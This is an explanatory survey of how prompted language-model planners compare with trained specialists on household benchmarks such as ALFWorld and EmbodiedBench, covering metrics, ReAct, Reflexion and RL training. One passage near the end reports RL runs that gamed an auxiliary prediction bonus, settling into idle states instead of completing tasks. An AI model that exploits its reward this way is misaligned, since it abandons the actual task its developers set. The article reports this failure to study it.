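# Prompted language-model planners and trained specialists on embodied tasks: why a performance gap appears and what it means for generalist agents

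## What embodied planners do and how their success is measured

An embodied agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by acting in a physical or simulated environment. Examples include a robot that clears a table and a program that steers a simulated body around a kitchen to heat a potato. In many designs, a planner chooses the next high-level step, such as "open the fridge", and a separate controller turns that step into movement. In recent years the planner has often been a large language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text.

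Developers can get such a planner in two ways. They can prompt a large general-purpose model with instructions and examples, without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or they can train a model, often a much smaller one, to specialize in the tasks. Each approach has done better in some published comparisons. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a language model with two worked examples and beat an agent trained on about 100,000 expert recordings per task type. In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 3 billion parameters that outscored the prompted commercial model GPT-4o on another benchmark. The two comparisons used different tasks, models and surrounding software, so they don't show which approach is better in general.

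### Three benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from simulated homes. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven types of household task in 120 simulated rooms, with 8,055 expert demonstrations and 25,743 written instructions. The agent works from first-person camera images. Human participants completed 91% of a sample of 100 tasks, so the instructions are clear enough to follow.

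*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns six of those task types into a text game, in which the agent reads descriptions of the room and responds with short commands. It has 3,553 training tasks, and the standard test has 134 tasks in rooms absent from training.

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models on 1,128 cases in four simulated environments. EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, with 300 cases each, test household planning. EB-Navigation (300 cases) tests whether a model can find its way to an object, and EB-Manipulation (228) tests whether it can control a robot arm.

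| Environment | What the agent receives | What it can do | When an episode is cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | Instructions and camera images | 12 movements and object interactions, plus "stop"; for an interaction it must also mark the object's pixels | After 1,000 steps or more than 10 failed actions |
| ALFWorld | Goal and text descriptions | Text commands such as "go to", "take" and "clean" | After 50 steps in the original set-up |
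| EB-ALFRED | Instruction, camera image, text feedback | Eight types of ready-made skill, including "find" and "turn on" | After 30 steps |
| EB-Habitat | Instruction, camera image, text feedback | 70 skills in five categories | After 30 steps |
| EB-Navigation | Instruction, camera image, text feedback | Eight small moves, turns and camera tilts | After 20 steps |
| EB-Manipulation | Instruction, camera image, marked objects and their positions | Seven numbers that set the arm's position, rotation and grip | After 15 steps |

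### One task, from first observation to final check

One goal of ALFWorld's Clean & Place type is "put a clean soap bar in the bathtub basin". The episode opens with the goal and a list of the places in the bathroom (a toilet, a sink basin, some cabinets and the bathtub basin), but not the soap's location. The planner can learn what a cabinet holds only by going there and opening it, so it has to guess where soap is usually kept, look there, and keep track of where it has already looked.

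Chen and colleagues model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard framework for acting on incomplete information. At each step the planner draws an action *a* from a policy π(*a* | *L*, *h*), where *L* is the instruction and *h* is the history of observations and actions. The policy does not take the true state of the room as an input.

Search can take up most of an episode. *SkillScaffold* (2026), a paper on training agents by reinforcement learning, includes a log of nearly the same soap task, with a countertop as the destination. The agent took twenty turns to find the soap, then five to pick it up from the toilet, go to the sink, clean it, go to the countertop and put it down.

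Each of those commands calls a skill, an action that somebody else has already made to work. "Go to sinkbasin 1" is a single decision for the planner, but carrying it out in the visual simulator takes a series of small moves and turns. In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar and colleagues used a controller that computed the shortest path on a map built in advance. Choosing the movements themselves is called low-level control. On a robot arm, it means producing seven numbers at every step: three for displacement, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. A planner in ALFWorld or EB-ALFRED never produces these numbers, so a high score there is not evidence that it can control a grasp.

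Benchmarks also differ in how they divide the work between the planner and its skills. In ALFWorld, washing the soap is one command, but in EB-ALFRED the agent has to put the soap in the sink, turn the faucet on, turn it off and pick the soap up again. EB-ALFRED has a "find" skill that handles searching, while the ALFWorld agent has to go from cabinet to cabinet itself. The same household chore therefore tests mostly procedure in EB-ALFRED and mostly search in ALFWorld.

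When the episode ends, a program checks the state of the room against a list of goal conditions. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, give the usual rule. For a final state *s* and goal conditions *g*₁ to *g*ₖ,

Success(*s*) = 1 if *g*₁(*s*) and *g*₂(*s*) and … and *g*ₖ(*s*) all hold, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's declaration that it has finished does not affect its score, and near misses earn no credit. Huang and colleagues describe placements that the simulator accepts as valid but that put the object in the outer fixture instead of its basin. An agent that did this with the soap would score zero, even if it had found and washed it correctly.

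The success rate is the share of episodes that score 1. ALFRED also has a more lenient measure, goal-condition success, which is the fraction of conditions that hold at the end of an episode. Following the pattern of ALFWorld's tasks, the soap goal has three conditions: some soap bar is clean, some soap bar is in the bathtub basin, and the same bar is both. An agent that puts an unwashed bar in the tub scores 1/3 on goal-condition success but 0 on the strict measure. Two papers that report "success" may therefore be using different measures.

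### Prompting, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A prompted agent is a pretrained model that acts from instructions and examples in its input, with its weights unchanged. Its general knowledge, such as where people tend to keep soap, is in the weights from pretraining. Task details, such as the exact wording of commands, are in the prompt and are lost when it is removed. In-context demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task placed in the input, supply much of this detail. Yao and colleagues took three training tasks of each type, wrote thoughts into the action logs by hand, and put two of the three in each prompt. Yang and colleagues used ten examples by default.

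Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model further so that it reproduces recorded expert actions. The training data are pairs of a prompt *x* (the goal and the history so far) and the expert's response *y*. Chen and colleagues minimise

Loss(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ Σⱼ log π(*y*ᵢⱼ | *x*ᵢ, earlier tokens of *y*ᵢ; θ),

where θ stands for the weights, *N* is the number of pairs and *y*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the *i*-th response. The loss is high wherever the model gives a low probability to what the expert wrote next, and training shifts the weights to raise that probability. Knowledge of the task ends up in the weights, where it stays when the prompt changes. For EB-ALFRED the recordings came to 913 episodes, or 8,834 training samples. Plain imitation has a known weakness: the model practises only on situations that the expert got into. For BUTLER, the agent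 that came with ALFWorld, Shridhar and colleagues used a variant called DAgger, in which the learner acts and a rule-based expert supplies the right action for whatever situation the learner has reached.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own attempts, scored by a reward, so it needs no expert recordings. In the simplest case the reward *r* is 1 when the state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The difficulty is getting a first success to learn from. In 2020 Shridhar and colleagues tried RL on ALFWorld with an agent that had to compose its commands token by token, and it made no real progress. They estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at about 7 in 10⁴⁴. ERA addresses this by running SFT first and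 adding smaller rewards for subgoals.

### The ReAct and Reflexion loops

ReAct is a prompting method in which the model alternates written thoughts with actions and observations. Yao and colleagues describe it as expanding the agent's choices from *A*, the set of actions the environment accepts, to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all pieces of text. A choice from *L* is a thought. It does not change the environment or return new information, but it is added to the context the model reads at the next step.

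The loop runs as follows:

1. The harness, meaning the software around the model, passes it the goal, the examples and the history so far.
2. The model writes a thought or an action.
3. If it wrote a thought, the harness adds the text to the history and returns to the model.
4. If it wrote an action, the environment carries it out, and the harness adds both the action and the resulting observation to the history.
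5. The loop repeats until the goal holds or the steps run out.

In household tasks the model itself settles when to write a thought, and most actions go without one. Here is an invented trace for the soap task, in the style of ALFWorld:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soap is often near the toilet or the sink. I will start with the toilet. | go to toilet 1 | On the toilet 1 is a soapbar 1. |
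| 2 | | take soapbar 1 from toilet 1 | The soapbar 1 is now in hand. |
| 3 | The bar has to be clean before it goes in the tub. | go to sinkbasin 1 | The sinkbasin 1 is empty. |
| 4 | | clean soapbar 1 with sinkbasin 1 | The soapbar 1 is clean. |
| 5 | Only the placing is left. | go to bathtubbasin 1 | The bathtubbasin 1 is empty. |
| 6 | | put soapbar 1 in bathtubbasin 1 | The soapbar 1 is in the bathtubbasin 1. All goal conditions hold. |

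Reflexion adds a second loop around this one, across whole attempts. In the version that Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, ran on ALFWorld, it goes like this:

1. A ReAct agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator looks for signs of failure. ALFWorld signals only completion, so one version uses a simple rule: the attempt has failed if the agent repeats the same action with the same result for more than three cycles, or takes more than 30 actions.
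3. A language model reads the log of the failed attempt and writes a short lesson.
4. The harness stores the lesson, keeps only the latest three, and resets the room.
5. The agent tries again with the lessons in its input.

The weights never change, so everything the agent has learned is in those few sentences. Suppose a first try at the soap task used up 30 actions on cabinets. The lesson might read "I looked only in closed cabinets; next time I will check the toilet and the sink first", and the trace in the table could then be the second attempt. In a real example from Shinn and colleagues, an agent that had to examine a mug under a desk lamp found the mug on desk 1, then went to desk 2 and tried in vain to use a lamp there. The agent noted in its lesson that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second attempt it went straight to that desk. Some of what it carried over was a better approach,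 and some was just the lamp's location.

### The gap, and what a fair comparison needs

The gap is the success rate of a trained specialist minus that of a prompted agent on the same tasks, in percentage points, so it is negative when the prompted agent does better. Small gaps are hard to tell from random variation when the test set is small. For example, an agent whose true success rate is 80% will score between about 73% and 87% on ALFWorld's 134 tasks in 95% of tests, by the usual binomial approximation.

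Chance is a smaller concern than the different conditions under which the two agents often work. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the harness on DeliveryBench, a simulated delivery job scored by hourly profit. Swapping only the memory component, with the same model (GPT-5 mini) and ReAct prompting, raised profit from 8.54 to 30.67. If a specialist and a prompted agent use different harnesses, a gap between them could come from the harnesses and have little to do with training. A fair comparison requires, in particular, the same observations, permitted actions, step limit, number of attempts and access to training tasks.

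An agent's observations include whatever part of its history it can still read. If it has no record of searching a cabinet, it may well search it again. The ALFWorld prompt in *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on RL for language-model agents, contains only the two most recent observations and actions. BUTLER received the opening description of the room and a queue of five recent observations, and a ReAct agent normally has the whole history.

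The same 2026 prompt also lists the admissible actions at every step, so the model only has to choose one. BUTLER had to compose each command itself, and a malformed command returned only "Nothing happens". The list prevents such errors and can also hint at the next move.

Step limits matter because a run that fails under a limit of 30 might succeed under 50. Yao and colleagues report that some ALFWorld tasks take even an expert more than 50 steps.

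Comparisons go wrong most visibly when methods get different numbers of attempts. Reflexion's ALFWorld result counts a task as solved if any of twelve trials succeeds, so it isn't comparable to a specialist's result from a single try. Milder forms of this problem are common. Yao and colleagues report the best of six prompts for their own agent (along with the average) and the best of eight training runs for BUTLER. BUTLER could also try up to five alternative commands whenever one failed.

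Access to training tasks is the hardest condition to equalise, since a specialist is by definition trained on them. A comparison can still give both sides the same pool of training tasks and keep the test tasks from both. Prompted agents also draw on that pool for the examples in their prompts. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that the ReAct prompts for ALFWorld always use examples of the same task type as the test task. For the soap task, the prompt contains two solved Clean & Place problems, chosen by someone who already knew the type of the test task.

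## Scores of prompted commercial models and trained specialists on the same benchmarks

The ReAct prompts for ALFWorld produced the best-known early result in favour of prompting. Yao and colleagues ran PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, on the 134 test tasks. The best of their six prompts reached 71%, against 37% for the best of eight training runs of BUTLER, a gap of −34 points (specialist minus prompted model). Picking the best prompt favours ReAct, but the six prompts averaged 57%, and even the worst, at 48%, beat BUTLER's best run.

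The result is less informative about training in general, because BUTLER, which dates from 2020, was a weak specialist by later standards. Trained agents now score above 90% in the same game.

*LLM-Planner* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2022) prompted GPT-3 to write high-level plans for ALFRED tasks and passed them to the perception and navigation modules of an existing system. The prompts drew on about 100 recorded examples, under 0.5% of ALFRED's paired instructions and demonstrations. The combined agent came close to systems trained on the full set, while those systems completed hardly any tasks when trained on only the same 100 examples. This is good evidence that a prompted planner needs far less task data, but weaker evidence that prompting can replace training on ALFRED, because the perception and navigation modules were not prompted.

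### ALFWorld scores in papers of 2025 and 2026

ALFWorld is now a standard test for reinforcement learning (RL) methods for language-model agents, and many of the recent specialists come from papers on these methods. Most of them start from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Liang, Feng and colleagues (*SAPO*, 2026) and Du, Liu and colleagues (*Depth Before Breadth*, 2026) each proposed a new RL method and trained versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Lu, Yao and colleagues (*SKILLO*, 2026) gave the model written advice during training and gradually withdrew it. Xu, Zheng and Mu (*RoboAgent*, 2026) combined supervised fine-tuning with RL to train a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model.

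In *EmbodiSkill*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two prompted commercial models from December 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In *SGG-ReflAct*, Jung and Jung (2026) tested the older GPT-4o with several prompting methods, including their own, which has the model check its progress against a subgoal at every step.

| Model | Approach | Input | Success rate (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
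| GPT-4o | Prompted | Camera images | 24.0 | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | Text | 48.0 | Du and colleagues; Liang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | Text | 60.3 | Du and colleagues; Liang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompted | Text | 70.9 | Ju and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompted | Text | 82.1 | Ju and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | Text | 83.6 | Xu and colleagues |
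| GPT-4o | Prompted, with worked examples | Text | 78.4 to 90.3, depending on the method | Jung and Jung |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | Trained | Camera images | 77.6 | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | Trained | Text | 94.0 | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5, 3 and 7 billion | Trained | Text drawn as an image | 87.9 and 89.8 | Lu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Trained | Text | 90.1 | Du and colleagues |
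| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Trained | Text | 94.6 | Liang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Trained | Text | 96.1 | Du and colleagues; Liang and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | Trained | Text | 98.7 | Liang and colleagues |

The trained models that read text score between 88% and 99%, and no prompted model in the table gets above 90.3%. The size of the gap depends almost entirely on which prompted score one picks. A 7-billion-parameter specialist that scores 96.1% leads GPT-4o by 48 points when GPT-4o scores 48.0%, but by only 6 points when GPT-4o scores 90.3%. On this test, the score of a 90% agent varies by about 5 points in either direction by chance.

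### Why GPT-4o's score ranges from 24% to 90%

The lowest score, 24.0%, is GPT-4o's when working from pictures of the rooms, whereas all its other scores come from the text game. The model that Xu and colleagues trained also scored lower with images, at 77.6% compared with 94.0% for text. GPT-4o's 24.0% should therefore be compared with the trained model's 77.6%, a gap of about 54 points, and not with any trained score from the text game. Xu and colleagues took both of their GPT-4o figures from earlier papers, so this comparison still combines one group's prompts with another group's specialist.

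Among the text scores, 48.0% appears most often, but the repetition doesn't make it more reliable, because later papers seem to have reused a single set of runs from 2025. Du and colleagues state that they took their baseline results from two earlier papers. Liang and colleagues report the same figures as Du and colleagues for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the decimal, in all six task types.

GPT-4o also seems to have had little help in those runs. Both papers list the small Qwen models with ReAct and with Reflexion as separate baselines, but list each commercial model only once, without either method. The amount of history in the prompt probably mattered too. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), which trained agents in the software framework behind the 48.0% figure, describes prompts that contain the current observation and a bounded summary of what came before. If GPT-4o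 played under the same conditions, which seems likely, it could lose track of which cabinets it had already opened.

Jung and Jung used a different setup, giving their agents worked examples in the prompt and the full history of the episode. Under those conditions, GPT-4o solved 78.4% of the 134 tasks without writing any thoughts. It solved 80.6% with standard ReAct, and 89.6% and 90.3% with the two methods that check progress at each step. So 30 of the 42 points between 48.0% and 90.3% appeared before any special reasoning method was added.

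These papers don't show how much of those 30 points comes from the examples, the longer history or the wording of the instructions, because nobody changed one of them at a time. One hint comes from a smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which Lu and colleagues measured at 31.3% with a plain prompt and 48.4% once the prompt contained written advice about the tasks. But the plain-prompt score varies between papers, and Du and colleagues list 14.8% for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

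The choice of test rooms explains much less of the spread. ALFWorld has one test set in rooms that also appear in training and another, the standard 134 tasks, in new rooms. Papers do not always make clear which set they used. Du and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both list an earlier RL-trained Qwen2.5 model at 90.8%, but in Xu and colleagues' table the model scores 90.8% in familiar rooms and 89.0% in new ones. Some headline scores for specialists may therefore come from familiar rooms. However, GPT-4o scored 78.6% in familiar rooms and 83.6% in new ones, and this 5-point difference is too small to explain a 42-point spread.

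### Newer commercial models

GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% (95 of 134 tasks), which is surprisingly low for 2026. PaLM reached almost the same score in 2022 with the best of six ReAct prompts, and GPT-4o's best score is 19 points higher. This doesn't show that commercial models stopped improving at household tasks, because Ju and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash directly as baselines, without the evolving instructions that their paper is about. Gemini 3 Flash solved 15 more tasks than GPT-5.2 in the same harness, so the choice of commercial model matters a good deal even when the set-up is fixed.

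According to that paper's abstract, its agent had a 93.28% success rate, a relative lead of 31.58% over GPT-5.2. The difference is 22 percentage points.

The same effect of set-up is even clearer on EmbodiedBench. On its 300 household tasks in the Habitat simulator, Xu and colleagues list GPT-4o at 59.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at 58.7%. Ju and colleagues measured 40.0% for GPT-5.2 and 46.0% for Gemini 3 Flash on a test of the same size and structure. GPT-5.2 is a much later OpenAI model than GPT-4o, so its 19-point lower score almost certainly reflects a difference in prompts or software. That difference also affects how to interpret the 52.3% scored by Ju and colleagues' own best agent, which is above both commercial models they ran but below the older GPT-4o score.

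On EB-ALFRED, the benchmark's other household test, the best prompted and trained models that Xu and colleagues list have nearly equal scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 67.7% of the 300 tasks and their 3-billion-parameter specialist solved 67.0%, a difference of two tasks. The specialist clearly beat GPT-4o, which solved 56.3%. But training on ALFRED data does not guarantee a lead over GPT-4o, since other trained agents in the comparison scored 35.6%, 55.3% and 62.7%.

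The tie in the averages conceals different strengths:

| Task group (50 tasks each) | GPT-4o, prompted | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | RoboAgent, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 64 | 68 | 72 |
| Common-sense references to objects | 54 | 68 | 48 |
| Complex instructions | 68 | 70 | 64 |
| Objects described by appearance | 46 | 68 | 78 |
| Objects described by location | 52 | 62 | 60 |
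| Long tasks | 54 | 70 | 80 |

Each group has 50 tasks, so only the wider differences are worth considering. The specialist did worst on tasks where the instruction names an object indirectly and the agent has to work out what it is, scoring 20 points below Claude. It did best on the long tasks. These results fit the two models' training, since Claude has broad knowledge from pretraining and the specialist has practiced this simulator's procedures.

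All of these commercial models now have successors. Ju and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on the ALFRED tasks, so the near-tie on EB-ALFRED describes models from 2024 and early 2025.

### VisualAgentBench, where the trained models lost

*Visual Agent Bench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest published case of prompting beating training. The benchmark has 746 test tasks in five environments. In the two embodied environments, the agent does household chores in the OmniGibson simulator and collects items or fights monsters in the game Minecraft. The other three involve phone apps, websites and the visual styling of web pages. In each, the agent works mainly from images and chooses high-level actions such as "grasp" or "craft".

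Liu and colleagues prompted nine commercial models and fine-tuned eight open ones on 4,482 recorded trajectories from all five environments combined. GPT-4o averaged 36.2%, and the best open model, InternVL-2, averaged 16.0%. The conference version, *VisualAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), added a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL model that scored 15.6%, so GPT-4o's lead over the best open model did not change.

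| Model | Approach | OmniGibson (%) | Minecraft (%) | Average over all five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 41.4 | 55.2 | 36.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 24.3 | 56.0 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted | 22.1 | 41.4 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Prompted | 4.4 | 11.2 | 6.3 |
| InternVL-2 | Fine-tuned | 16.0 | 28.4 | 16.0 |
| GLM-4V | Fine-tuned | 8.8 | 19.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-VL | Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 18.1 | 5.7 |

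Fine-tuned InternVL-2 scored 25 points below GPT-4o on OmniGibson and 27 points below it on Minecraft. With 181 and 116 test tasks, these gaps are too large to attribute to chance. Training did help the open models, which could rarely follow the prompt in preliminary trials and scored 0%. After fine-tuning, InternVL-2 beat Gemini 1.0 Pro in four of the five environments, including both embodied ones, but still trailed the best commercial models.

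Several features of the training explain why. The datasets were small, with 872 trajectories (about 20,000 steps) for OmniGibson and 382 (about 5,000 steps) for Minecraft. By comparison, Xu and colleagues generated 640,000 samples for the first stage of training their ALFRED specialist and 690,000 for the second, although many of these were questions about what an image showed, with answers taken from the simulator. The OmniGibson tasks are also long, averaging 23 steps per recorded trajectory, against fewer than 8 in ALFWorld.

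The open models learned only by imitation and never practised in the environments, whereas most of the specialists with scores near 90% on ALFWorld improved through their own attempts. For OmniGibson, the recordings they imitated came from programs that experts wrote to solve the tasks. For Minecraft, the researchers collected successful runs from prompted commercial models such as GPT-4o, which used a memory of easier subtasks. A model trained on GPT-4o's successes has few examples of the tasks GPT-4o fails, so it would have been surprising if it had scored far higher than GPT-4o.

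Each fine-tuned model also used one set of weights for a simulated kitchen, a Minecraft world, a phone and a web browser, so it was not a specialist in the strict sense. Without a version of InternVL-2 trained on OmniGibson alone, it is hard to say how much this lowered their scores. VisualAgentBench is strong evidence that a modest amount of fine-tuning does not reliably overtake a good prompted model, but it is much weaker evidence about what a specialist could do after training on thousands of tasks in a single environment.

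Liu and colleagues expected larger open models and more high-quality trajectories to narrow the gap. The ALFWorld results support the need for more high-quality trajectories more than the need for larger models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can score above 90% on ALFWorld, so size is not always the obstacle, at least when the rooms are described in text.

### What the tables cannot show

The trained scores call for some of the same caution as the prompted ones. Du and colleagues list proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, at 54.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 80.4% for the 7-billion one. Liang and colleagues ran PPO on the same two models and got 93.0% and 95.8%. The change they point to is that their version estimates how good a decision was once per turn, while the earlier one did so for every token. Du and colleagues report 96.1% for their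 own method on the larger model, which is about 16 points above the older PPO baseline but 0.3 points above the newer one.

Randomness in training adds to this. Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, and it finished at 68.6% in one run and 57.9% in the other. Error bars in these papers often leave out that variation. Du and colleagues calculated theirs by testing a single trained model three times. Jung and Jung's error bars show the spread across task types, from runs with a single seed. With GPT-4o, their method beat its closest rival by one task, 90.3% to 89.6%.

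Papers that introduce a training method tend to tune it carefully and borrow a prompted baseline, while papers that introduce a prompting method compare it with other prompts. Jung and Jung include no trained agent at all. Neither group has much reason to find the best version of the other's method. Almost no pair of rows in the ALFWorld table is a fair comparison.

Even a pair that did qualify would not show what causes the gap, because a specialist differs from a prompted agent both in its weights and in having had access to thousands of training tasks. Ju and colleagues partly separated the two. They kept the weights of the open model Qwen3.5-27B fixed and had another model write and revise a page of instructions based on Qwen's attempts at the training tasks. Qwen's success rate on the test tasks rose from 61.2% to 93.3%, which is in the range of the trained specialists. At least in this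 text game, a large part of the specialists' advantage might come from what they learned about the tasks, whether or not that knowledge is stored in the weights.

Alongside the borrowed commercial scores, the RL papers list scores for the same small Qwen model before and after training, a comparison that avoids some of these problems.

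## Experiments that train and prompt the same model

In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld with prompts alone, then trained the same two models by RL and compared the results. Several later papers copy this comparison. The prompted and trained versions of each model start from identical weights, so model size and pretraining cannot explain the difference between them.

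| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion (%) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.1 | 14.8 |
| ReAct prompt | 12.8 | 31.2 |
| Reflexion | 21.8 | 42.7 |
| RL with PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 |
| RL with GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| RL with GiGPO, their own method | 86.7 | 90.8 |

The RL scores are averages over three training runs. GiGPO raised the smaller model's score by 83 points over plain prompting and the larger model's by 76. Its gains over Reflexion, the best prompting method in the table, were 65 and 48 points. The plain-prompt score is also less certain than the trained one, since Lu and colleagues got 48.4% from the larger model by adding written advice to the prompt. The trained model is still 42 points ahead of that result, far more than chance could produce on 134 tasks.

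Training helped most on the longer tasks. With a plain prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model moved a single object to a new place in 33% of attempts, and training raised that to 98%. Success rose from 3% to 89% on tasks that require cooling an object first, and from 3% to 79% on tasks with two objects.

Part of the gain may come from adapting to the harness, whose prompt contains only the last two observations and actions. Over thousands of practice episodes, a model can learn behavior that suits this short history, whereas a prompted model has to act on it without that training.

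New runs have given similar trained scores. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 75.8% for GRPO and 85.5% for GiGPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both within about three points of the original figures.

### How the training works

SFT and RL change the weights in similar ways, but SFT learns from an expert's actions. In RL the model acts for itself, and training then raises or lowers the probability of its own tokens according to a number called the advantage, *A*, which measures how much better things went than usual. In simplified form, the loss is the SFT loss with the factor *A* added:

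RL loss = −Σ *A* · log π(model's own token)

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat what it did, and a negative one makes it less likely. The full RL methods also limit how much one batch of experience can change the model, and penalise it for moving too far from a reference version.

The methods differ mainly in how they compute *A*. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict how well an episode will go, and uses that prediction as the standard for "usual". GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no critic. The model makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting point, eight in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, and GRPO compares them with one another:

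*A*(attempt *i*) = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*),

where *R* is an attempt's total reward, 10 for success and 0 for failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation about 4.3, so the successful attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

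GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so an agent that wandered into a dead end, came back and then succeeded gets as much credit for the dead end as for the step that found the object. GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation) keeps this advantage and adds a second one for individual actions. It finds states that occurred in more than one attempt, or more than once in the same attempt, and compares the actions taken there. Each action's return is the final reward, multiplied by 0.95 for every further step the agent took to reach it.

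Suppose the task is to heat an egg and put it on the countertop. In each of three attempts, the agent reaches countertop 1 empty-handed, but the eggs are on countertop 2.

- Attempt A goes straight to countertop 2 and finishes six steps after that move. The return is 10 × 0.95⁶ = 7.35.
- Attempt B tries the garbage can, returns to countertop 1, and then goes to countertop 2 and finishes as A did. Its first move from countertop 1 has a return of 10 × 0.95⁸ = 6.63, and its later move has 7.35.
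- Attempt C goes to a cabinet and never finds an egg. The return is 0.

The four returns have a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 3.09. The step-level score for attempt A's move is therefore (7.35 − 5.33) / 3.09, or about +0.7. GiGPO adds this to the GRPO score:

| Move from countertop 1 | Return | GRPO score for the whole attempt | Step-level score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: to countertop 2 | 7.35 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
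| B: to the garbage can | 6.63 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| B: to countertop 2 | 7.35 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| C: to a cabinet | 0 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −3.1 |

GRPO alone cannot distinguish B's detour from B's good move. With the step-level score, the detour earns less, but still more than zero because it eventually led to an egg. The comparison takes almost no extra computation because it reuses attempts the model has already made.

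GiGPO may not be the best way to assign credit, since the PPO runs of Liang and colleagues scored higher on both models. But training improves on prompting whichever of these methods is used.

The repeated states also show that some of the model's improvement came from revisiting states less often within an attempt. With eight attempts per task, a state that turns up ten or more times must include repeat visits within a single attempt. Early in training, such states made up about 22% of the distinct states that the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached. By the middle of training their share had fallen to about 15%, and near the end most states turned up six to eight times, or about once per attempt.

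A model can also learn from a copy of itself that is given extra text. *Trust Is Not Enough* (Lan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) added this kind of self-distillation to GiGPO. During training, the copy receives text such as a skill drawn from earlier attempts, and assigns probabilities to the actions that the ordinary model chose without that text. Training then pushes the ordinary model towards the actions that the copy rated as likely. With no extra text at test time, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 96.1%, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO alone. Training can therefore put at least some of what a good prompt supplies into the weights.

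RL can also fail badly. Wang gave models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters a small extra reward for predicting the next observation well, to provide feedback before the first success. When every attempt in a group fails, rewards differ only by this bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences up to full size. Bonuses of 0.01 and 0.03 become advantages of −1 and +1, and so do bonuses of 0.001 and 0.003, so making the bonus smaller does not help. Every run that kept both the bonus and the division collapsed. On ALFWorld, the models ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks, because they had settled into situations where nothing happened. Removing only the division brought the success rate back to the level of training without the bonus.

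### Why imitation alone falls short

When a model trained only on expert recordings makes a mistake, it may reach a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Researchers call this covariate shift because the situations at test time differ from those in training.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it is in situations like the expert's, and an episode lasts *T* steps. The chance that its first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε. In the worst case the model never recovers and pays a cost of 1 for that step and every later one. Adding up the possibilities gives

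extra cost ≤ ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the episode length. With a 1% error rate, the extra cost is at most 2.1 in a 20-step episode and 8.2 in a 40-step one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the cost. If the model can recover within, say, three steps, the extra cost is at most about 3ε*T*, or 0.6 and 1.2. Practice in the environment can teach this recovery. DAgger, the method behind BUTLER, does it with an expert's corrections, and RL does it without an expert, by rewarding the attempts that get back on track.

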